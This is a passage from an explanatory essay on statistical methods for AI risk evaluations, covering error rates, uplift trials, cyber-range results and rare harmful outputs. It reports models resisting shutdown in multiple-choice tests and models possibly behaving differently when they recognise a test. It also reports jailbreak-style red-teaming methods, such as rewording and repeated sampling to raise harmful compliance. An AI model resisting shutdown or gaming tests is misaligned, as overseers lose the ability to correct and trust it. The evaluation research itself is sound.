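Giving both models the same tasks, as Miller recommends, can reduce the number of attempts needed, depending on how often one model succeeds where the other fails. If their results were unrelated, two models with a 30% success rate would disagree on 42% of tasks. If they disagree on only 21%, which is plausible for two versions from the same developer, about 520 shared tasks are enough, which halves the total number of attempts. But the original example would still have too few tasks. With the same scores on 200 shared tasks and 21% disagreement, the upper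 bound would still be about 8 points.

The Code's rule applies to every relevant benchmark, so a harmless model is even less likely to pass. If two models are equally capable and the new one has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent benchmarks, it will pass all five only about a third of the time. A developer may well prefer to test the new model directly against a danger threshold. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, while ruling out a rate of 1% takes only 299 prompts if none of them produces a harmful answer.

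The Code limits the gradual drift that can occur when each model only has to resemble the last. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" therefore shouldn't serve as the reference for the next one.

### Choosing error rates by cost

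Nothing so far justifies the 5% level itself. Psychologists argued about this in 2018, when one group proposed lowering the conventional level to 0.5%. Another group, led by Daniël Lakens, replied in "Justify Your Alpha" that researchers should justify the level they choose. Alpha is the usual symbol for that level, which is the limit a test sets on its error rate.

The best error rates depend on the size of the test as well as on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose harmless and dangerous models are equally common, and missing a dangerous model is five times as bad as flagging a harmless one. With 50 attempts, it is best to flag any model that succeeds at least 2 times, which wrongly flags 8.9% of harmless models. With 200 attempts, the best bar is 8 successes, which wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless models and misses 0.05% of dangerous ones. An evaluator who instead chose the lowest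 bar that kept false alarms under 5% would set it at 6, wrongly flagging 1.6% of harmless models, over ten times as many, and catching very few more dangerous ones.

Kaur gives a general formula. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. The developer should release the model only if

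P(data | dangerous) / P(data | safe) ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*).

This supplies the cut-off that Neyman and Pearson left to the investigator, but it requires a prior, which they did not use. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a delay, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. In the 50-attempt example, no successes give a ratio of 0.0085, which just meets this limit, while one success gives 0.094, which exceeds it. When the dangerous rate is ten times lower, the test requires about ten times as many attempts without a success.

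Few developers have stated the losses needed for such a calculation. All twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

They don't need very precise numbers, though. In the 50-attempt example, with even odds, a bar of 2 is best if a miss is anywhere from about 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Two officials who put the ratio at 2 and 10 can therefore choose the same bar.

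### Thresholds from expected harm

Cost can also help determine the threshold itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for all developers, because companies now respond differently to similar results. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

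For misuse, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm per success.

They calculate this with and without the AI model and take the difference. For cyber offence, they start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in existing damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, many of which are their own guesses, giving the public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They compare this with a $1 billion benchmark borrowed from California law, although the law's figure is for a single incident. To stay below the benchmark, a developer would have to cut the exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create.

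But the threshold Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on these sums. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if its rate of completing the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. They require the lower confidence bound to exceed zero so that the verdict won't depend on one lucky attempt. This doesn't work, because a model with a true rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success puts the exact lower bound above zero. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the safeguards in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

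For biology, they use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars, and conclude that they can't yet set a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of their frequency or success against experience. Developers also lack a shared test of the whole process that they haven't already mastered. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.5's help to people planning an attack at 1.97 times the baseline, slightly below the signal level of 2. It reported no confidence interval, so nobody can tell from that number whether the model's true effect was below the level.

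For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues don't estimate harm, since there is no precedent to model. Based on the companies' own policies, they would set the threshold at progress five times faster than a past trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.7 times the trend, so the model did not cross the threshold. But they give no interval for this ratio, and they calculate both the recent rate and the trend from the difference between two models' scores. If each score were uncertain by about 5 points either way, as Anthropic's index score for Mythos 5.1 was, and the errors were unrelated, a 95% interval for the ratio would extend slightly past 5.

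The three proposals differ across risk domains because the available evidence differs. Cyber offence has a repeatable test, biology has neither a suitable test nor a record of attacks, and AI research has a trend. If someone built a safe, realistic test of the whole path to a biological weapon, the cyber offence rule could apply to it almost unchanged.

### A decision made once

Fisher's objection to long-run error rates seems to apply to an official who is judging only one model. The Neyman-Pearson reply is that her rule covers a series of decisions, even if the models differ.

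Suppose an institute tests 100 models a year, of which 10 are dangerous. It gives each model 50 attempts at a task. If it holds back every model that succeeds at least twice, it will hold back about 8 harmless models a year and miss a dangerous one about every three years. If it requires at least three successes, it will hold back about one harmless model and miss about one dangerous model each year. A government can sensibly prefer one of these sets of errors to the other without knowing which models will be misjudged.

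A company that uses software to check thousands of AI outputs is a clearer example of such a series. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) tests a method for limiting how often such a system releases a wrong answer. At a strict setting, the system released no wrong answers on tasks the AI could not solve, and released answers on 77% of the tasks it could. At a looser setting, it released answers on 99% of the solvable tasks, but also on 6.7% of the unsolvable ones. The release rate on solvable tasks matters because a useless system that never released anything would also make no false releases.

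The same is true of a safety institute that flags too many models. If only 2 of its 100 models are dangerous and it uses a bar of 2, about 82% of its alarms will be false. Developers would have good reason to expect any alarm to be a mistake, and officials might start to ignore the alarms. Running more tests makes this worse. A harmless model that faces ten independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 8.9%, has a 61% chance of failing at least one.

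The reply is weaker when one miss could be catastrophic. If the rule misses 3.4% of dangerous models, an institute that tests 20 of them has about a 50% chance of missing at least one. The institute should therefore limit the chance of any miss in the whole series, not just the average miss rate. To keep that chance below 5%, it would have to miss no more than about 0.26% of dangerous models. In this example it could do so with 115 attempts per model and a bar of 4 successes, and would wrongly flag only 2.9% of harmless models.

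This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the institute uses the same poor prompts on every model, it may miss all 20, and extra attempts won't help.

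## Measuring how much a model helps people: randomised uplift trials

To measure how much a model helps people, an evaluator needs an uplift trial, in which researchers decide at random who gets access to the model. Giving the model more attempts shows only what it can do by itself. Developers rarely publish uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

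### Why assign people at random?

Suppose people who choose to use a model do better in a laboratory than people who don't. The model may have helped them, or they may have been keener. Nobody can observe how the same people would have done without it. But if a coin toss decides who gets the model, keen people are equally likely to be in either group, and so are people with advantages the researchers never thought of. Any difference between the groups then comes from the model or luck.

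A *randomisation test* calculates how likely luck alone would be to produce the difference. Suppose eight novices try a procedure, four of them with a model, and only those four succeed. If the model made no difference to anyone, the same four people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. As with the eight cups in Fisher's tea experiment, the chance of randomly picking those four to get the model is 1 in 70, which is the p value. When the outcome is either success or failure, statisticians call this randomisation test *Fisher's exact test*.

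This p value is valid even if the volunteers aren't typical of anyone, because the probability comes from a random assignment that the researchers actually carried out. Fisher's objection to imaginary "repeated sampling from the same population" therefore doesn't apply. But researchers can't tell from this test whether the model would help a terrorist as much as it helped the volunteers.

A tiny trial may not answer even the first question. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot that also had eight participants. Anthropic saw no sign that its model helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it. If all eight people succeed, every possible assignment of people to groups gives the same result, so the p value is 1.

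### Whom to count, and what to compare

The sample size is the number of units, usually people, that the researchers assigned at random. A novice who tries a task ten times still counts as one person. If 150 people work in teams of three and each team either gets the model or doesn't, the sample size is 50. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, advise researchers to consider how participants might influence one another when choosing the unit. For example, if the students in a class are likely to swap tips, it is better to assign whole classes.

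The control group usually gets the internet, which Anthropic calls the most easily accessible alternative to a model. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, reports that some control groups could consult human experts instead. The internet is becoming harder to use as a control because search engines now give AI-written answers. Researchers can block these answers, but then they measure what AI adds to an internet that no longer exists. If they allow them, they measure what a new model adds to existing ones. Each new model might then add only a little while the total grows large, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

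Researchers also have to choose in advance a primary outcome, the result that will decide the main test. Completing a whole dangerous procedure is closest to the real threat, but few novices will manage it. More will manage a single step, but helping them with one step may not make them dangerous.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed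 the results didn't know who was in which group.

The five tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

If the models made no difference, the same nine people would have succeeded anyway, and a random split would put at least four of them in the model group 76% of the time. This is the p value, which Hong and colleagues report as 0.759. The test is one-sided, so it tests only whether models help. Hong and colleagues assigned morning and afternoon volunteers separately, so a test that followed the design would reshuffle people only within their own session, but this would probably change little.

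A reader can conclude from this p value only that the trial gave no evidence of help on the primary outcome. The confidence interval is more informative. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the completion rate. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. A regulator who had set a margin of 10 points could accept this result, but one who wanted to rule out a doubling could not. A margin in points is easier to relate to harm, because the number of extra successful attackers depends on how many points the model adds to each attacker's chance of success.

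The trial also compared the groups on each task:

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only | One-sided p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |

Whether the result for growing cells is statistically significant depends on the choice of test. Hong and colleagues originally planned to use a z-test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, but switched to Fisher's exact test because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks. A basic z-test would have given a p value of 0.042 for growing cells, significant at the 5% level, although a common correction for small samples raises it to 0.059. They switched before they knew who was in which group, so they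 could not have chosen the test to get a particular result.

The p value for growing cells also falls to 0.025 if we count only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned. If having a model made struggling novices less likely to give up, the people who remained in the two groups would no longer be comparable, though the groups lost similar numbers (13 with models and 12 without). Hong and colleagues also didn't correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each involves a different skill. That is reasonable for a reader who was interested in growing cells before seeing the results, but not for one who picked it because it had the smallest p value.

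After the main analysis, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled information across all five tasks. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with a 77.8% probability that AI access helped.

The 77.8% means that the models probably helped, whereas the similar-looking p value of 0.759 means that luck could easily explain the result on the primary outcome. The two analyses differ mainly because the Bayesian model used much more data. If we apply Bayes's rule to the primary outcome alone, with a uniform prior for each group's completion rate, the probability that the models helped is only a little over one in three.

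Partial progress also suggests that the models helped. Hong and colleagues recorded how far people got on the last four tasks, and those with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The steps are not independent, since someone who gets stuck early also misses the later ones. A second Bayesian analysis treated each person's furthest step as one observation and gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped.

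The trial measured how much novices gained from the models, and an expert user may gain much more. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. But the tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial was too small.

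Suppose instead that a model doubles the completion rate from 5% to 10%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 431.

A slightly more exact formula gives 435. With 76 people per group, the power is about 21%, so roughly four out of five such trials would miss the doubling. A one-sided z-test would need about 340 people per group, and its power with 76 would be about 32%.

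A doubling is much easier to detect when the starting rate is higher. Detecting an increase from 20% to 40% takes only about 81 people per group. Researchers can therefore learn more from the same number of volunteers by choosing an easier outcome, as long as success at it is still relevant to the threat.

Small trials are common. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 participants split into two equal groups would have about a 17% chance of detecting the increase from 5% to 10%.

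Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would make such effects even harder to detect. A trial would need about 737 people per group, and one with 76 per group would have a power of about 5%. This strict threshold makes sense for a scientist announcing that a model helps people, since other researchers will build on the claim. It would be a poor trigger for safeguards, because it reduces false alarms by missing far more real effects. Kelly and colleagues also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which are more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model.

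### A trial with a numerical threshold

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Opus 4 with explicit risk thresholds. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had the model. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group scored 25% on average and the model group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

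This is below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. That was sensible, because the trial was too small to show whether the true uplift was below 2.8. Anthropic reports both averages with "± 13%". If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it runs from 0.8 to 7.6, so the interval includes 2.8 in either case.

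If the figures are standard deviations, the averages were almost three standard deviations apart, so a trial with about 18 people was easily large enough to show that the model helped with this task. The trial could not settle whether the model helped too much.

A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. With a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high, so the model could not have reached the limit of 5 times. (Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.) In a later trial, Anthropic asked experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Claude Opus 4.5's uplift was 1.97, just below the signal level of 2. The model group averaged 0.668, so the control group must have averaged about 0.339. If it had averaged 0.334, the uplift would have reached 2.

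Hong and colleagues' volunteers also had access to Claude Opus 4, but the models made no detectable difference to how many completed the central laboratory tasks. The two trials are compatible, because writing a plan is different from carrying it out. Anthropic calls written plans an imperfect proxy for real attacks, since they don't test practical skills or access to materials. But two regulators who each saw a different trial could form very different impressions of the same generation of models.

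### When models change faster than trials

Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last session. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that its new Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. We can't check that judgement with a trial of novices using mid-2025 models.

Models can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues' volunteers got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The comparison between the groups is still fair because the whole model group got them at the same time, but it measures the effect of that summer's changing set of models, not of any one model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had a worse problem in a cybersecurity study. A model that was supposed to stay the same began refusing more requests, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

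Evaluators can rerun an automated test on a new model overnight, but for a new trial they have to recruit new people. Reusing the control group from an earlier trial would save money but lose the benefit of random assignment, because the two groups might then differ in many ways besides access to the model. Anthropic gave people two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the equivalent Opus 4.5 trial, and the control group's average score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. If Anthropic had compared the people who used Opus 4.5 with the control group from the Opus 4 trial, the uplift would have been about 2.4 times, well above the signal level.

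The interviewees suggested several ways to make trials faster or more reliable. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model, and research groups could share standard tasks. When a company releases a product in stages, researchers could compare people who have it with people still waiting, as long as the order doesn't depend on who would benefit most. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) advises on each stage of an uplift study, from design to documentation. Its intended readers include companies subject to the EU's AI Act.

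One interviewee pointed out that a trial measures how well people use a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know how well they will use it after years of practice. No significance test or better method can measure that in advance, so the developer has to forecast it or leave a safety margin.

### Which tool, and does the domain matter?

Hong and colleagues used ideas from all three schools in a single trial. They set the sample size with a Neyman-Pearson power calculation, tested the primary outcome with Fisher's exact test, and used Bayesian models to estimate how much AI access helped. This is close to the toolbox Gigerenzer recommends. Fisher's test is suited to testing whether a model made any difference, but judging whether the uplift exceeds a danger threshold requires either a test with that threshold as the margin or a posterior probability that the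 uplift is above it.

A cyber-offence trial with the same design would call for the same statistical tools. If researchers randomly gave half of a group of novice hackers a model and recorded who broke into a practice network, they could use Fisher's exact test as Hong and colleagues did. If the hackers worked in teams, the researchers would count teams instead of individuals. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that a cyber trial's practice environment might not resemble real networks, but biologists face a similar problem, and changing the statistical test would not solve it.

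A persuasion trial usually measures opinions on a scale, so researchers would compare averages instead of counting successes. They could still use a randomisation test, reshuffling people between the groups many times and checking how often the difference in averages is at least as large as the real one. Large samples are easier to get in these trials, so even very small differences can be detected. Suppose 5,000 people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. A difference of 2 points between equal groups would have a p value of about 0.005 but might not matter to anyone, so the researchers would again need a margin. If everyone discussed the same policy, the trial would also show little about how persuasive the model is on other policies.

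These differences come from the type of outcome and the number of people, and they also occur within biology. Anthropic's graders scored written plans on a scale, as in a persuasion trial, while Hong and colleagues counted successes, as one would in the hacking trial.

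## Single successes, zero successes and rare behaviour

An uplift trial compares averages, but some dangers don't depend on an average. A model that has broken into a well-defended network once can evidently do it, whatever its success rate. If a model has failed every time, its measured success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. Behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will probably never turn up in a test, though it could happen every day when people are using the model.

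### One success

If a model can't do a task at all, its success rate is exactly zero. A single genuine success refutes the hypothesis that the model can't do the task, so the evaluator doesn't need a significance test.

She does need to be sure that the success was genuine. Kaur calculates that if the evaluator's procedure would wrongly report a success with probability ε, a reproduced success favours "capable" over "incapable" by 1/ε to 1, which is 100 to 1 when ε is 1%. One right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options favours "capable" by at most 4 to 1, because random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

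Luck of that kind could not explain AISI's results on its Zero Energy network, published on 1 December 2026, because nobody could guess the scrambled password that the models had to find. The network belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models' only instruction was to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

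| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time per success | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per success | $168 | $429 | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

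For each Astra model, one success would have been enough to show that it could take over this network without human help. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which a model can receive for a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. The rating's other criterion concerns "many" systems, and no number of runs on one network could show that a model meets it.

A success proves only that the model can do the task it faced, which here was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers them to have started, in effect, with a foothold inside the network. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, which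 worked badly in the simulation, and no security team was watching. More successes under these conditions would not show that the models could get in from outside or avoid detection. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

An evaluator needs more than one run to measure a model's reliability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would win 12 times in a row only 5% of the time. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is therefore 78%. The bound for GPT-6 Astra, with 11 successes, is 76%. The evaluator can't distinguish the two models by their success rates but can by their times and costs, and an attacker would care about a 60% drop in price.

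Researchers at Princeton argued for repeated runs in a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They ran 14 models five times on each task and found that the same model often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Low reliability is a problem for a company that wants a model to handle refunds, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model.

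A single success also proves nothing about uplift, which still requires a comparison with people who don't have the model.

### No successes

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. Even without those changes, its true success rate could be above zero, and we can calculate how high it could plausibly be given the number of failures.

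If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Zero successes would be even less likely at any higher rate. The bound is 13.9% with 20 attempts and 1.0% with 300. If Sol made 12 attempts, as the other models did, its bound would be 22%.

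A simple approximation works for large *n*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives 15% for 20 attempts, which is slightly too high, and 1% for 300.

The bound has to be compared with a tolerated rate, particularly if the developer has the burden of showing that a model is safe. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does this for an automated evaluation system that might wrongly let components through. The system let through none of 20, so the upper bound was 13.9%, below a tolerance of 20% set beforehand. The paper counts this as confirmation of safety, but adds that it doesn't mean the system has no false positives or will work on other kinds of component. A finer count, 0 of 54, would lower the bound to 5.4%, but the same component can appear in it under several conditions.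 Those results may not be independent, and the paper rightly treats the second figure as descriptive.

When a model gives no harmful answers in a test, the strength of the evidence for its safety depends on which rates of harmful answers the evaluator is comparing. Kaur considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. No harmful answers in 520 would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it would favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

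One harmful answer in 520 proves that the model can give such answers. It also favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would give about five on average. An evaluator could therefore correctly report the result either as proof of a danger or as evidence that the danger is fairly small.

### Why the bound covers only what was tried

The calculation assumes that future attempts will be like the ones in the test, but attackers may use better prompts, spend more on computing or give the model better tools. Each change produces a new success rate that the test did not measure.

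Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much the wording of a request can change how often a model complies. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without any tricks, and estimated how often five small models would comply. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about once in 5,000 attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 45% of the time when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

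An evaluator who used the first wording 300 times would have a 94% chance of seeing no harmful answers. She would then report an upper bound of 1%, which would be correct for that wording. This example concerns a model's willingness to answer, but the same problem affects capability tests whenever a better prompt would bring out a skill that a worse one doesn't. She can reduce the problem by sampling many wordings and tools as well as many attempts, and by counting each wording as one cluster, but she can't remove it, because someone may find an approach she didn't think of. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

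### Success in *k* attempts

Someone who has *k* independent attempts, each with success rate *p*, will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. But a test of 20 attempts would produce no successes 90% of the time, and a test of 300 would produce none 22% of the time. So even if all 300 attempts in a test fail, a persistent attacker could still be almost certain to succeed.

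Evaluators call this measure *pass@k* when they test skills, and attack success rate at *N* attempts when they test safeguards. They have to calculate it for each task and then take the average, because it can't be worked out from the average success rate. For example, two models could each succeed in 10% of attempts across ten tasks, one by succeeding 10% of the time on every task and the other by always succeeding on one task and never on the rest. With 20 attempts at each task, the first model will solve 88% of the tasks on average and the second will solve 10%.

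If the evaluator has made at least *k* attempts, she can estimate the measure directly. The model that succeeded in 2 of 50 hacking attempts is an example. If we pick 10 of those attempts at random, the chance that they include a success is

1 − C(48, 10)/C(50, 10) = 0.36.

So a model that looks 4% successful gives an attacker with ten tries about a one in three chance.

To predict results beyond the number of attempts she made, she needs an assumption about the success rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, the same kind of curve as in the earlier Bayesian calculation, as the prior for each harmful request's unknown success rate, then updates it from a limited number of attempts. The choice of prior strongly affects the prediction when there are no successes to learn from. After 300 failures,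 a uniform prior gives a 77% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. After the same 300 failures, a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, which puts half its weight on rates below 0.1%, gives a 14% chance.

The right value of *k* depends on the attacker, so the risk domain affects *k* but not the formula it goes into. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a success on Zero Energy was $168. If each attempt cost that much, a model with a success rate of only 0.5% would need an average of $33,600 per success, which a criminal gang could afford. But a real company's security team might notice the first few failures and lock the attacker out. Somebody who steals a model and runs it privately to design a weapon can plan without that limit, though each attempt in a laboratory still takes time and materials.

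### Measuring rare behaviour

To test what happens when someone keeps asking, Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they first took one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, and then took 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
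| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. But the second column depends heavily on the program that judges whether an answer is harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, since their totals are far lower. Still, evaluators who count single successes among thousands of answers should check those successes by hand.

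Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in 10 attempts and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each occurrence in samples from the unsafe version is therefore weighted by 1/1,000. In 500 samples there will be about 50 occurrences, with a total weight of 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

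The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works poorly if the unsafe version seldom gives the harmful answers that the original would give, because the estimate then depends on a few answers with very large weights. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Angell and colleagues could check it only where harmful answers were common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of their estimates, including one of about 5 in a trillion, are far too low to check this way.

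### Forecasting from the worst cases

Importance sampling estimates the risk from a request that the evaluator already has, whereas Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk from requests that nobody has made yet. They measure the probability that each test request will produce the bad behaviour, even if that request has never produced it. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

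In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. It would be 2.67 for 10,000 requests, a probability of 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. This means that −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the riskiest request's probability of success, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

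The assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. The largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues argue that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits their data.

They tested the method on attempts to get 2024 Anthropic models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. The forecast was too low, which makes a model look safer than it is, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell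 curve to all the requests.

The method also worked on misaligned choices, such as resisting being shut down. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions given to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions. The method's estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model would do in a real job.

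The forecasts assume that test requests come from the same population as requests in use. Sampling from past conversations may meet this assumption reasonably well for ordinary customers, but not for attackers who adapt to the model. The forecasts also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but popular models receive billions of requests. In the invented example, extending the line to a billion requests gives a probability of 45%. If the exponent shrank by a fifth instead of a third each time after the first 1,000 requests, the probability would be 9%. An evaluator could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to look harder, but shouldn't treat it as a measured rate.

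### When testing can't be enough

Some failures would be so harmful that even a tiny rate is too high. The Princeton researchers point out that a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly. Aviation has long faced this problem. A common target for catastrophic failures in an aircraft system is fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, which would take 1,000 systems running day and night about 340 years. They therefore also rely on evidence about how the system was designed and built.

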